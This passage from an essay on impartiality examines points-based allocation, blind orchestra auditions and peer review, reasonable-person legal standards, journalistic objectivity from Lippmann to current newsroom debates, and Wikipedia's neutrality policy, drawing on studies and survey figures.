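A town council has ten empty flats, and forty families want one. For years a housing officer chose the tenants after talking to each family. Now the council gives every family a point for each year it has lived in the town and a point for each child, and the ten families with the most points get the flats. A widow whom the officer never liked is pleased, because he can no longer turn her down. A refugee couple who arrived in the spring do worse, because the officer might have taken pity on them, and the council gives no points for having nowhere to live.

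The councillors decided what should earn a point, and most of them have lived in the town all their lives, so the points system isn't a view from nowhere. The widow can know this and still prefer the points to the officer's judgment. Even if nobody can be neutral, some people may have good reason to want officials to follow impersonal rules.

### Rules for officials nobody trusts

The American historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt numerical rules mostly when outsiders distrust those officials and can put pressure on them, rather than because officials admire the exact sciences or because numbers suit the powerful.

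In 1853 a committee of the British Parliament looked for a standard way to check whether life insurance companies were sound. The leading actuaries, who calculated the companies' risks, answered that no formula could replace the judgement of an experienced man of good character. Parliament largely left the matter to them for a long time.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, got no such deference. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only where benefits exceeded costs. Railways and power companies that stood to lose business disputed the Corps's figures, and so did rival government agencies. The engineers responded with increasingly detailed rules for pricing benefits, including recreation on the reservoirs. Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

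In Porter's history, as in Daston's, people with secure standing preferred to do without impersonal rules. But the Army Corps of Engineers' rules protected its engineers first, since they could answer a charge of favouritism by pointing to the calculation. The Corps's critics included railways and government departments, which could hire their own engineers. A family whose farm would be flooded by a planned reservoir had much less chance of making the Corps explain its calculations.

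### A lease and a handshake

Patricia Williams, the law professor whose race the law review's editors cut from her story, used her own experience to defend formal rules. In the 1980s, members of Critical Legal Studies, a left-wing movement in American law schools, argued that legal rights are too vague to decide cases and teach people to treat each other as opponents. In *The Alchemy of Race and Rights* (1991), Williams describes how she and Peter Gabel, a white colleague from that movement, both looked for flats in New York. Gabel gave strangers a $900 cash deposit without a lease, keys or a receipt because he felt that a handshake showed trust. Williams was renting from friends, yet she signed a long, carefully negotiated lease.

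Unlike Gabel, Williams couldn't assume that strangers would think her honest, so she wanted to show her landlords that she was a reliable tenant. For much of American history the law had treated Black people as property that others could buy and sell, so she saw being a party to a contract as a form of respect. She knew that rights hadn't ended racism, but she wanted to extend them to more people rather than give them up.

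Other critics of neutral-looking law shared her caution about discarding it. In *Twenty Years of Critical Race Theory*, Crenshaw (2011) places the movement's origins between liberal civil rights reform and Critical Legal Studies.

Williams's argument doesn't show that leases are neutral. The landlord usually writes the lease, and a tenant with equal legal standing may still have to accept a high rent. But a tenant with only a handshake agreement depends on how the landlord sees her, which is riskier for some people than for others.

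### Judging the argument, not the author

Randall Kennedy, a Black law professor at Harvard, defended impartial standards in universities in "Racial Critiques of Legal Academia" (1989). He was replying to Derrick Bell, Richard Delgado and Mari Matsuda, who had argued that law schools undervalued the work of minority scholars and missed the distinctive insights it offered. Lazos Vargas (2005) reports in *Taking the Academic Culture Wars Seriously* that Kennedy said the three tended to evade complications and had not persuasively supported their claims of racial exclusion. If professors cite minority scholars less often, prejudice is one possible cause, but proving it requires comparing the work itself. Kennedy also refused to treat an author's race as a credential. Universities had long judged Black scholars by their race, and he didn't want them to keep doing so, even in those scholars' favor.

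Stephen Carter, a Black law professor at Yale, gave an example of what troubled them both. A professor he met at a conference had read two of his articles and told him she would have got much more out of one of them if she had known he was Black. He asked why she couldn't evaluate the argument without regard to the colour of his skin.

Culp (1992), in *Voice, Perspective, Truth, and Justice*, argues that readers are always guessing who the author is. Most would take "Terry Miller of Harvard Law School" for a white man and "Leslie Holmes of Howard Law School" for a Black woman, since Howard is a historically Black university. He adds that white Americans listened differently to Black opponents of affirmative action because they were Black. Culp thinks a scholarly world in which race doesn't affect how people read might be desirable, but he doesn't think we live in one.

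He is probably right about readers, but this doesn't refute Kennedy. Readers who let their guess about the author affect how they rate an article are breaking the rule that Kennedy defends, and the author needs that rule to complain. Martha Nussbaum made a similar point for women in her 1994 review of the collection on feminism and reason. She thought custom harmed women and reason helped them, because people rarely ask for reasons for what they are used to.

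Kennedy's rule suits arguments better than testimony. A reader can check a legal argument without knowing who wrote it, but readers could not follow Patricia Williams's story about the boutique once the editors had cut any mention of her race.

### Reasonable to whom?

Impartial judges can still apply a standard that fits some people better than others. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done or felt. Judges used to say "reasonable man", and critics suspected that the standard still reflected a man's perspective after the wording changed.

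In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a US federal appeals court had to decide what a reasonable person would think of unwanted romantic attention. Kerry Ellison worked at a tax office in California, where Sterling Gray, a colleague she hardly knew, gave her a note saying he had cried over her. He later sent her a three-page typed letter while she was away on a training course. She was frightened. The trial judge called Gray's conduct "isolated and genuinely trivial" and dismissed her case.

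The appeals court reversed this decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that women are far more likely than men to suffer rape and sexual assault, so a woman may reasonably fear that such letters will lead to violence, while many men would see only a clumsy admirer. They wrote that a "sex-blind reasonable person standard tends to be male-biased", and asked instead how a reasonable woman would see Gray's behaviour. The dissenting judge thought the law called for a term that applied to everyone.

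Men and women differ slightly in what they regard as sexual harassment. Rotundo, Nguyen and Sackett (2001) combined 62 studies and found that women counted more behaviour as harassment, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen woman would take a stricter view than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time. A "reasonable woman" therefore has to represent many women who disagree with each other, and a judge could easily fall back on a stereotype of women as timid.

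In *Oncale v. Sundowner* (1998), a case about men harassing another man, the US Supreme Court said harassment should be judged from the perspective of a reasonable person "in the plaintiff's position". This seems better than either of the earlier standards because it applies the same rule to everyone but would still require a judge in Ellison's case to ask what she had reason to fear.

### Behind the screen

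Orchestras can avoid some of these difficulties, because a jury that doesn't know who is playing can't favour men. Until the 1970s conductors picked most of the players in the major American orchestras, often from the male students of a few teachers. Over the next two decades most of these orchestras began to hold at least the first round of auditions behind a screen. Some rolled out a carpet to muffle the candidates' footsteps. Others had women take off their shoes while the personnel manager, usually a man, made the footsteps instead. In 1968 the Black cellist Earl Madison sued the New York Philharmonic, arguing that its auditions were discriminatory because it didn't use a screen.

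The economists Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, used the audition records of eight orchestras to test whether screens helped women. Women did slightly worse than men in auditions with a screen and slightly better in those without one, but this may be because screens encouraged weaker players to apply. Goldin and Rouse therefore looked at musicians who had auditioned both ways. The table gives the share who got through each round. It leaves out preliminaries that led to a semifinal, because nearly all of those had a screen.

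| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |

They concluded that the screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50%, and her chance of winning a final severalfold. Politicians and TED speakers repeated these figures for years. The 50% probably reflects the rise from 19.3% to 28.6%. The figure for finals comes from a very small sample, in which women won four of 17 attempts with a screen and two of 23 without one.

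The estimates are uncertain even after adjusting for the year and other factors. Goldin and Rouse estimated that, compared with men, women gained 11 percentage points from the screen in these preliminaries and 33 in finals, but lost 24 in semifinals. Their standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly −2 to 24, −2 to 69 and −50 to 3. They estimated that the screen raised a woman's chance of being hired by only about one point, which was also not statistically significant, though fewer than 3% of candidates won any audition. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged that some results failed the usual tests of statistical significance and that the semifinal result went in the opposite direction. They suggested that juries who could see the semifinalists may have tried to get more women into the finals.

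Few people who cited the study mentioned these warnings. In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman complained that he couldn't work out where the 50% came from. A blog post, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, notes that the lowest p-value in the main table, 0.042, comes from one of at least eight tests, and that correcting for multiple tests raises it to about 0.33. In The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), the columnist Faye Flam replied that noisy data don't prove the screen had no effect. She is right, but the study is much weaker evidence for screens than its fame suggests.

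A newer study, *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024), has a clearer result. It examined auditions at 13 French orchestras between 2001 and 2021, and took account of whether men or women usually play the instrument. It analysed 1,339 performances from after the first round. We can use its coefficients to calculate a woman's odds of passing a round relative to a man's, where 1 means equal odds.

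| Share of women among the instrument's players | With a screen | Without a screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When juries could see the candidates, they favoured whichever sex usually plays the instrument. Men who played the flute were disadvantaged much as women who played the trombone were. The exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is statistically significant at the 1% level. It fits the idea of an unmarked category, a group treated as the default, except that the default sex changes with the instrument, and so does the sex protected by a screen that hides the candidates.

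Hiding names can hurt a group that judges would otherwise favour. Reason's *Junk science* points to a 2017 Australian government trial in which more than 2,000 public servants drew up shortlists from sample applications. They were about 3% more likely to shortlist a woman when they could see her name, and about 3% less likely to shortlist a man when they could see his. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 American experiments that used 243,202 made-up job applications, and found no significant discrimination by sex overall but important differences between occupations. An employer therefore can't know whom a blind procedure will help without knowing which group its own recruiters favour.

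### Hiding authors' names

In single-blind peer review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, and in double-blind review they don't. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared the two at a conference on web search. They randomly assigned each reviewer to single-blind or double-blind review and gave each paper to two reviewers of each type.

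Reviewers who could see authors' names had 1.63 times the odds of recommending a paper by a famous author as reviewers who couldn't. The odds multiplier was 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a famous author's paper had a 20% chance of a favourable review from someone who couldn't see the names, it would have about a 29% chance from someone who could. For papers with a female author the multiplier was 0.78, which was not significant in this experiment but was in line with earlier ones. One weakness is that reviewers chose which papers to bid for, and those who saw names preferred papers from top institutions, so the two groups may have read the papers with different interests. Other researchers have since questioned the design.

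*Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a newer field experiment with 530 conference submissions, found that single-blind and double-blind review predicted about equally well which papers would later be published. The names don't seem to have helped reviewers spot good work, which seems to weaken the argument that fame is evidence because someone who has written good papers before will probably write another. But men listed as first author got slightly higher ratings under both systems, and the gap was larger when reviewers couldn't see the names. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both, partly because reviewers disagree so much anyway. Information Matters' *Does Double-Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* (2022) describes a study in which hiding names made reviewers disagree even more.

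Fewer studies have looked at race. Between 2000 and 2006, Black scientists were 55% as likely as white scientists to win grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reviewers' knowledge of the applicants contributed to the gap. New reviewers scored 1,200 old applications, some with the applicants' names and institutions removed. Removing these details cut the gap in scores between Black and white applicants with similar applications from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations, because white applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores stayed the same.

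Perhaps reviewers had been giving white applicants extra credit for their reputation or university, or perhaps white applicants had relied more on their track record in their proposals and lost more when staff deleted it. Staff spent two to eight hours removing identifying details from each application, yet reviewers still identified the scientist or research group 21% of the time.

### What a screen leaves in place

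If the town council removed names from its housing forms, the officer couldn't act on a grudge against the widow, but the refugee couple would still have no points. If the shipyard that trained only men hid the names on its welding test, women would still pass at less than a third of the men's rate. In both cases, hiding the names doesn't change the standard for who counts as deserving or skilled.

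Blinding can remove bias only where a judge would have used the hidden information. The NIH tells its reviewers to score "investigators" and "environment" as part of an application's merit. A scientist at a rich university with famous colleagues therefore gets a better score under the rules, even from a reviewer with no prejudice. Deleting her name would conflict with this standard, and the agency would have to decide whether to fund good plans or people who have already done well.

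Evaluators can also reward something that looks like merit but isn't. *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, a study of research proposals to the Gates Foundation, found that women got lower scores than men although the reviewers didn't know who had written what. Much of the gap came from wording. Men used more broad terms and women more narrow, technical ones, and reviewers preferred the broad ones. The reviewers were impartial between applicants, but their taste in wording still favoured men. The researchers compared scores with later results, a test that didn't depend on anyone's taste, and found that high-scoring wording did not predict better research.

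Few standards are as easy to test as the one used in blind auditions, where a jury judges how well someone behind a screen plays set pieces alone for a few minutes. Parodi and colleagues treat the jury's choice as the objectively better musician, but that player is better by the jury's standard. In 2020 Anthony Tommasini, then chief classical music critic of The New York Times, argued that orchestras should give up blind auditions. The New York Philharmonic, which Madison had sued half a century earlier, had one Black player. Tommasini thought that the best candidates play almost equally well, so an orchestra could also consider who would teach well, bring in new music or make the orchestra look more like its city.

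An orchestra might well want those things. But juries who could see the candidates used to hire their friends' students, and the French juries who could see them preferred women on the flute and men on the trombone. The Philharmonic could keep the screen and still change the standard, for instance by asking finalists to play chamber music or teach a lesson. It could also cover travel costs, which most candidates pay themselves, so that more musicians could afford to audition.

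## Should news organisations and reference works try to be neutral?

A reporter has to know who is speaking, so he can't use a screen as orchestras do in auditions. Suppose a mayor running for re-election says that burglaries in her town have doubled in a year. The police recorded 410 last year and 390 this year. A reporter could write that the mayor says burglaries have doubled and her opponent disagrees, or he could write that the police figures contradict her.

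The first report is neutral because it favours neither candidate, but its readers will not learn whether burglaries have doubled. The second will help the opponent, but it is impartial because the reporter goes only by the evidence. American journalists have called both kinds of report "objective", which has caused much of their argument about the word.

### A method for people with opinions

In the nineteenth century most American newspapers openly backed a party. The Associated Press, founded in 1846, sold them bare facts, and each paper could add its own slant. In 1896 Adolph Ochs bought the struggling New York Times and promised to report the news "impartially, without fear or favor". *A Test of the News* (Lowery, 2023) quotes a 1911 textbook that told reporters not to editorialise, partly because no paper could afford to offend a large group of readers.

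Lowery took his title from a 1920 study in which the journalists Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz examined the Times's coverage of the Russian Revolution. The paper had told its readers at least 91 times that the Bolshevik government was about to collapse, and had reported atrocities that never took place. Lippmann and Merz thought the reporters wanted to win the war and stop Bolshevism, and so believed officials and exiles who told them what they hoped to hear. They didn't accuse the reporters of lying.

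A reporter could have made all these mistakes without printing a single opinion. Lippmann therefore wanted journalists to work more like scientists, by testing what their sources told them and looking for evidence against their own hunches. *Journalism's Essential Value* (Sulzberger, 2023) quotes a summary of the idea by Tom Rosenstiel, who has written a standard book on journalism: "Their methods of reporting had to be objective because they never could be."

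If the reporter on the burglary story suspects the mayor of exaggerating to win votes, Lippmann's method requires him to look for reasons she might be right. For example, people may have stopped telling the police about burglaries. He could ask insurance companies how many burglary claims they received, and if the number had doubled, that would support the mayor.

The method is better at correcting for one reporter's wishes than for wishes shared by the whole newsroom, as Lippmann's own career shows. In 1919 he proposed that Black and white Americans live in equal but separate societies, and during the Second World War he spread false claims about Japanese Americans in his column.

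### From method to manner

The historian Andie Tucher (2023) says in *Not Exactly Lying* that most people now define objective journalists as those who don't admit to bias, go beyond a simple balance of two sides, or think critically. Lippmann had meant objectivity to be a process, not an attitude.

The change probably happened partly because editors can see opinions more easily than methods. An editor can spot a loaded adjective in seconds, but would have to redo some of a reporter's work to find out whether she tested her sources.

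Employers could also use "objectivity" as a pretext for punishing reporters. In 1935 the Associated Press fired a reporter, Morris Watson, saying his work wasn't objective. The National Labor Relations Board and the Supreme Court both found that it had really fired him for organising a union. Lowery thinks employers have often used "objectivity" in a similar way since, to punish reporters for personal remarks rather than errors in their work.

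### Accurate reports of false charges

In February 1950 Joseph McCarthy, a Republican senator, told an audience in West Virginia that he had a list of 205 Communists in the State Department. Within days he changed the number to 57. He never published the list, but newspapers across the country reported the charge.

A reporter who wrote "Senator McCarthy said that 205 Communists work in the State Department" could defend every word, especially if he added the department's denial. But readers wanted to know whether the charge was true, and the report established only that McCarthy had made it. Including the denial made the matter look like an ordinary dispute between two sides, although McCarthy had produced no evidence. Checking a charge might also take a reporter weeks, and McCarthy could quickly make new ones in the meantime.

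The rule that reporters should pass on what public figures say, without comment, is the same for everyone, but in practice it favours people whose words are news. A senator's accusation went on the front page because he was a senator, and the clerks he accused had no such advantage.

The journalist Dan Kennedy wrote in 2026 that McCarthy's campaign discredited the just-the-facts version of objectivity. He describes a 1954 speech by Palmer Hoyt, the editor and publisher of The Denver Post, who had stood up to McCarthy when much of the press was timid. Hoyt criticised this version of objectivity, but he also said that many newspapers were still McCarthy's "apologists, even his devotees", so neutral reporting was only part of the problem. Lippmann's method would have helped, because a reporter who followed it would have asked to see McCarthy's list.

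### Halfway is also somewhere

Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, borrowed Nagel's phrase "the view from nowhere" in 2010 to describe the neutral manner that had replaced objective method in journalism. In his account, journalists who adopt this manner try to win trust by advertising that they have no view of their own. They often place themselves between two parties and treat that position as impartial, which also protects them when either party accuses them of bias.

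Rosen used "the view from nowhere" to criticise reporters who claim the authority of having stepped back from their own views when they have only taken a position midway between the opposing sides. Nagel meant almost the opposite by the phrase, a person who keeps stepping back from her own view and never finishes. Rosen thought journalists should do more of that.

The midpoint between political positions is a poor guide to the truth, because politicians can move it. Suppose one party wants to leave a town's library budget alone and the other wants to cut it by 10%. A reporter who treats the midpoint as the sensible position will favour a 5% cut. If the second party asks for 40% the next year, the midpoint will be 20%, even though there is no new evidence about libraries.

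Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about AI systems in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, arguing that moderate views are political too and that refusing to take a side tends to favour the stronger one. But they agree with the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they suggest eight ways to approximate it, such as setting out every reasonable view or telling users which way a system leans. Most are sensible, though one, a system that mirrors each user's politics, looks more like giving up on neutrality than approximating it.

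Rosen's alternative was for journalists to tell readers where they are coming from, much as some researchers do in positionality statements. There doesn't seem to be much demand for this. In the Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 168 April 2025 Final Topline* (2025), a survey of 9,397 American adults, only 25% thought it extremely or very important for journalists to share whether they support a party or cause, and 46% thought it not too or not at all important. More thought it extremely or very important for journalists to share how they handle mistakes (66%) and how they choose the people in their stories (49%). Respondents seem to care more about a reporter's methods than her loyalties, which is closer to Lippmann's view than to Rosen's.

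### Neutral to which reader?

In a 2020 opinion article for The New York Times, Lowery argued that when editors discuss objectivity, they usually try to predict whether a sentence will seem objective to an imagined reader, "who is invariably assumed to be white". If he is right, editors treat white readers as the default and judge a sentence neutral when it doesn't upset them.

His best example is the phrase "officer-involved shooting", which journalists take from police press releases. It leaves out who fired, while "police shooting" is shorter and more informative. The longer phrase may sound neutral to someone who trusts the police, but it will probably sound evasive to neighbours of the person the police shot.

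A harder example is from 2019, when President Trump told four congresswomen to "go back" to the countries they came from, although three of them were born in the United States. Many news organisations avoided calling this racist. An editor could reasonably say that a reporter should give the president's words and the women's birthplaces and let readers judge. But the euphemisms that Lowery complains of, such as "racially charged", are also judgements, only vaguer.

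Lowery also points to who works in newsrooms. When George Floyd was killed in 2020, The Philadelphia Inquirer had one Black man on its metro staff, in a city that is nearly 40% Black. This suggests whose reactions editors find easiest to imagine, but it doesn't show which reader they had in mind. Commercial pressure could produce the same result, since a paper that avoids offending its largest group of readers will make that group the default, even if nobody intends it. Lowery partly accepts this, saying that advertisers and audiences often dictate journalists' standards.

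Many readers thought Lowery was attacking objectivity itself. He denies this in *On journalistic "objectivity"*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter, Mosaic Theory. As an example, he says it was raining in Washington as he wrote, and a reader shouldn't feel neutral about whether the ground outside his home was wet. He wants newsrooms to hire people from many more backgrounds, and he wants reporters to commit to rigour, fairness, context, transparency, nuance and clarity. The historian David Greenberg had objected that a reporter on a daily deadline can't work out the right moral posture on a political issue. Lowery says he never asked reporters to do that. But Greenberg has a point, because Lowery's 2020 article called for "moral clarity" in labelling politicians who use racist stereotypes, and deciding when that label fits is partly a moral judgement.

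### Defending the principle, or the word

Martin Baron, executive editor of The Washington Post when Lowery worked there, defended objectivity in a 2023 speech, reported in Brandeis University's *Defending objectivity in journalism*. "Objectivity is not neutrality", he said, and it doesn't mean giving opposing arguments equal weight when the evidence points overwhelmingly one way. He admitted that journalists had often failed badly, partly through prejudice and arrogance, but thought the problem was that they hadn't lived up to the principle. This is very close to what Lowery says.

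Baron (2024), in *The Case for Objective, Investigative, and Local Journalism*, also compares journalists with judges and doctors, whom everyone wants to be objective. The comparison works well for checking facts, but an editor also chooses which stories to cover, whereas a judge hears the cases other people bring. If a paper reported every burglary in the rich part of town and none in the poor part, each story could be accurate and fair, but readers would still get a false picture of the town. Lowery's gravest charges are about what papers leave out. He says some of the most powerful papers in the South refused to cover the civil rights movement at all.

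Sulzberger, the publisher of the Times and Ochs's great-great-grandson, prefers the word "independence". In 2018 his reporters found that Rod Rosenstein, a senior Justice Department official, had suggested secretly recording President Trump. Rosenstein was overseeing the inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the story made many of Trump's critics furious. They thought the paper should have withheld it because Trump would use it as an excuse to fire Rosenstein and end the inquiry, though few of them said it was false.

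This is a strong case against letting reporters' political hopes decide what they publish. The critics wanted the Times to hide a true and important fact because of a prediction that turned out to be wrong, since Rosenstein stayed in his job until the inquiry was over.

Sulzberger's rules on wording are more open to Lowery's objection. The Times generally uses the public's everyday language, so that campaigners can't win arguments by controlling the vocabulary. For example, it prefers "Latino" or "Hispanic" to "Latinx". Everyday language is mostly the majority's language, so a small group may have to wait a long time before the paper adopts its word for itself. The rule does little harm in the case of "Latinx", because few Latinos use the word.

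Others would rather drop the word "objectivity". Leonard Downie, another former executive editor of the Post, and Andrew Heyward, a former president of CBS News, interviewed more than 75 news leaders, journalists and other experts for the Cronkite School's *Beyond Objectivity* (2023). They advise newsrooms to concentrate on original reporting, show readers how they did it, draw on their staff's different identities, and agree on core values. In *A new playbook for strengthening and transforming journalism*, they call the old standard "outmoded", but Lippmann could have accepted most of their advice.

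Heyward writes in the Local Media Association's *Journalistic objectivity has lost its relevance* (2023) that editors encourage young journalists to bring "their full selves" to work, then struggle to write rules about social media and political activity that won't damage the newsroom's credibility. The two camps disagree about such rules. Lowery thinks people should judge a journalist's impartiality only by her published work, while the Times forbids its journalists to support politicians or political causes. The ban doesn't change a reporter's beliefs, and it may keep readers from knowing about them and allowing for them. But few readers have time to check her work, and they can reasonably trust a story about the mayor less if its author campaigned for the opponent.

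Poynter (2023), a journalism institute's website, compared these essays and asked whether there was really a debate. In November 2026, Rosenstiel answered that there is less of one than there seems. He told podcast hosts in the Columbia Journalism Review's *If Objectivity Is Dead, Should Journalists Care?* that different views of objectivity hide a wider agreement about what journalism is for. He defines good journalism as "open-minded inquiry grounded in the discipline of verification". Sulzberger had already offered "open-minded inquiry" as a substitute for anyone who found the word "objectivity" too distracting. The new phrase is clearer, but editors who agree on it can still disagree about which stories to pursue and who should report them.

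### What the public and journalists want

American journalists and the public disagree about giving each side equal coverage. The 2022 figures come from the Pew Research Center's *U.S. journalists differ from the public in their views of 'bothsidesism'*, which surveyed 11,889 journalists and 9,388 adults, and from the Institute for Public Relations' summary of it. The 2025 figures come from *How Americans View Journalists in the Digital Age* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2025).

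| | Always equal coverage for every side | Not always |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Journalists, 2022 | 44% | 55% |
| Public, 2022 | 76% | 22% |
| Public, 2025 | 75% | 24% |

The questions differed slightly. The 2022 question was whether journalists should always "strive" for equal coverage, and the 2025 question was whether all sides always "deserve" it.

Eddy and colleagues also asked what journalists should do when a public figure says something false, and 82% said journalists should report the statement and make clear that it is false. At least 57% must have given both this answer and the earlier one, since 75% and 82% add up to 157%. So most Americans would probably want the reporter to give the mayor and her opponent the same space and also print the police figures. Only 7% wanted journalists to report false statements without correcting them, as much of the press did with McCarthy.

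Among journalists who said their outlet's audience leaned left, 69% thought that some sides don't deserve equal coverage, compared with 42% of those who said it leaned right. Younger journalists were also more likely to think so. Among the public, 87% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats wanted equal coverage in 2022, including people who lean towards each party.

People who distrust the news are more likely to want balance. In 2022, 84% of adults with little or no trust in news organisations favoured equal coverage, compared with 66% of those with a great deal or a fair amount. More balance may not win back the distrustful, though, because they may simply think that their own side gets too little space. One woman in a focus group laughed and said "When they agree with my politics" during a discussion of when a news source may offer opinions.

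Baron predicts that the public will trust journalists much less if they abandon objectivity. Downie (2023), in *Newsrooms that move beyond 'objectivity' can build trust*, expects the reverse. We can't tell from these surveys who is right, because people's opinions of current coverage don't show how they would react to different coverage. Trust is low, and in December 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 57% of adults had little or no confidence in journalists to act in the public's interest.

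### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's rules forbid its volunteer editors to publish their own research, so they can't do their own reporting. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) quote its neutrality policy at length in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Under this policy, editors should find reliable sources and represent the views in them in proportion to the support each view has. They should "describe disputes, but not engage in them". They should attribute opinions to whoever holds them, but state uncontested facts plainly, without "according to".

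Wikipedia's neutrality policy warns against a sentence in which Simon Wiesenthal calls the Holocaust a programme of extermination "but David Irving disputes this analysis". The sentence gives the two men equal space, as if historians were evenly divided, when nearly all of them reject Irving's view. A reporter who always gives both sides equal space would make this mistake, which the policy is meant to prevent.

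The policy is neutral between views only after editors have decided which sources are reliable, and that decision isn't neutral. Editors generally prefer scholarly books and journals, followed by established newspapers. An editor following the policy in 1950 would have found McCarthy's charges in many respectable newspapers. In the 1980s, she would have described the egg as passive and the sperm as active, because the biology textbooks did. If the published record leaves people out or gets them wrong, an editor who summarises it fairly will do the same.

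In spring 2018 a volunteer Wikipedia editor turned down a draft article about the Canadian physicist Donna Strickland because its sources didn't show that she was important enough. That October, Strickland shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. The editor had applied Wikipedia's rule as written. Other physicists knew Strickland's work well, but few people had written about her.

The rule makes unpublished knowledge harder to include. Indigenous oral traditions may record a flood accurately, but an editor normally can't cite a storyteller's account until a geologist or an anthropologist publishes it. Castro-Gómez might recognise his zero point here, except that Wikipedia's editors know they wrote the rules and debate them on public pages open to anyone.

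There is also a good reason for the rule. Without it, thousands of anonymous volunteers would have to decide for themselves whether a new theory of cancer was any good, and the most persistent would often win. But the rule means the encyclopedia can't be ahead of its sources. The British physicist Jess Wade has written many hundreds of Wikipedia biographies, mostly of women and minority scientists, but she can write only about people whom others have already covered.
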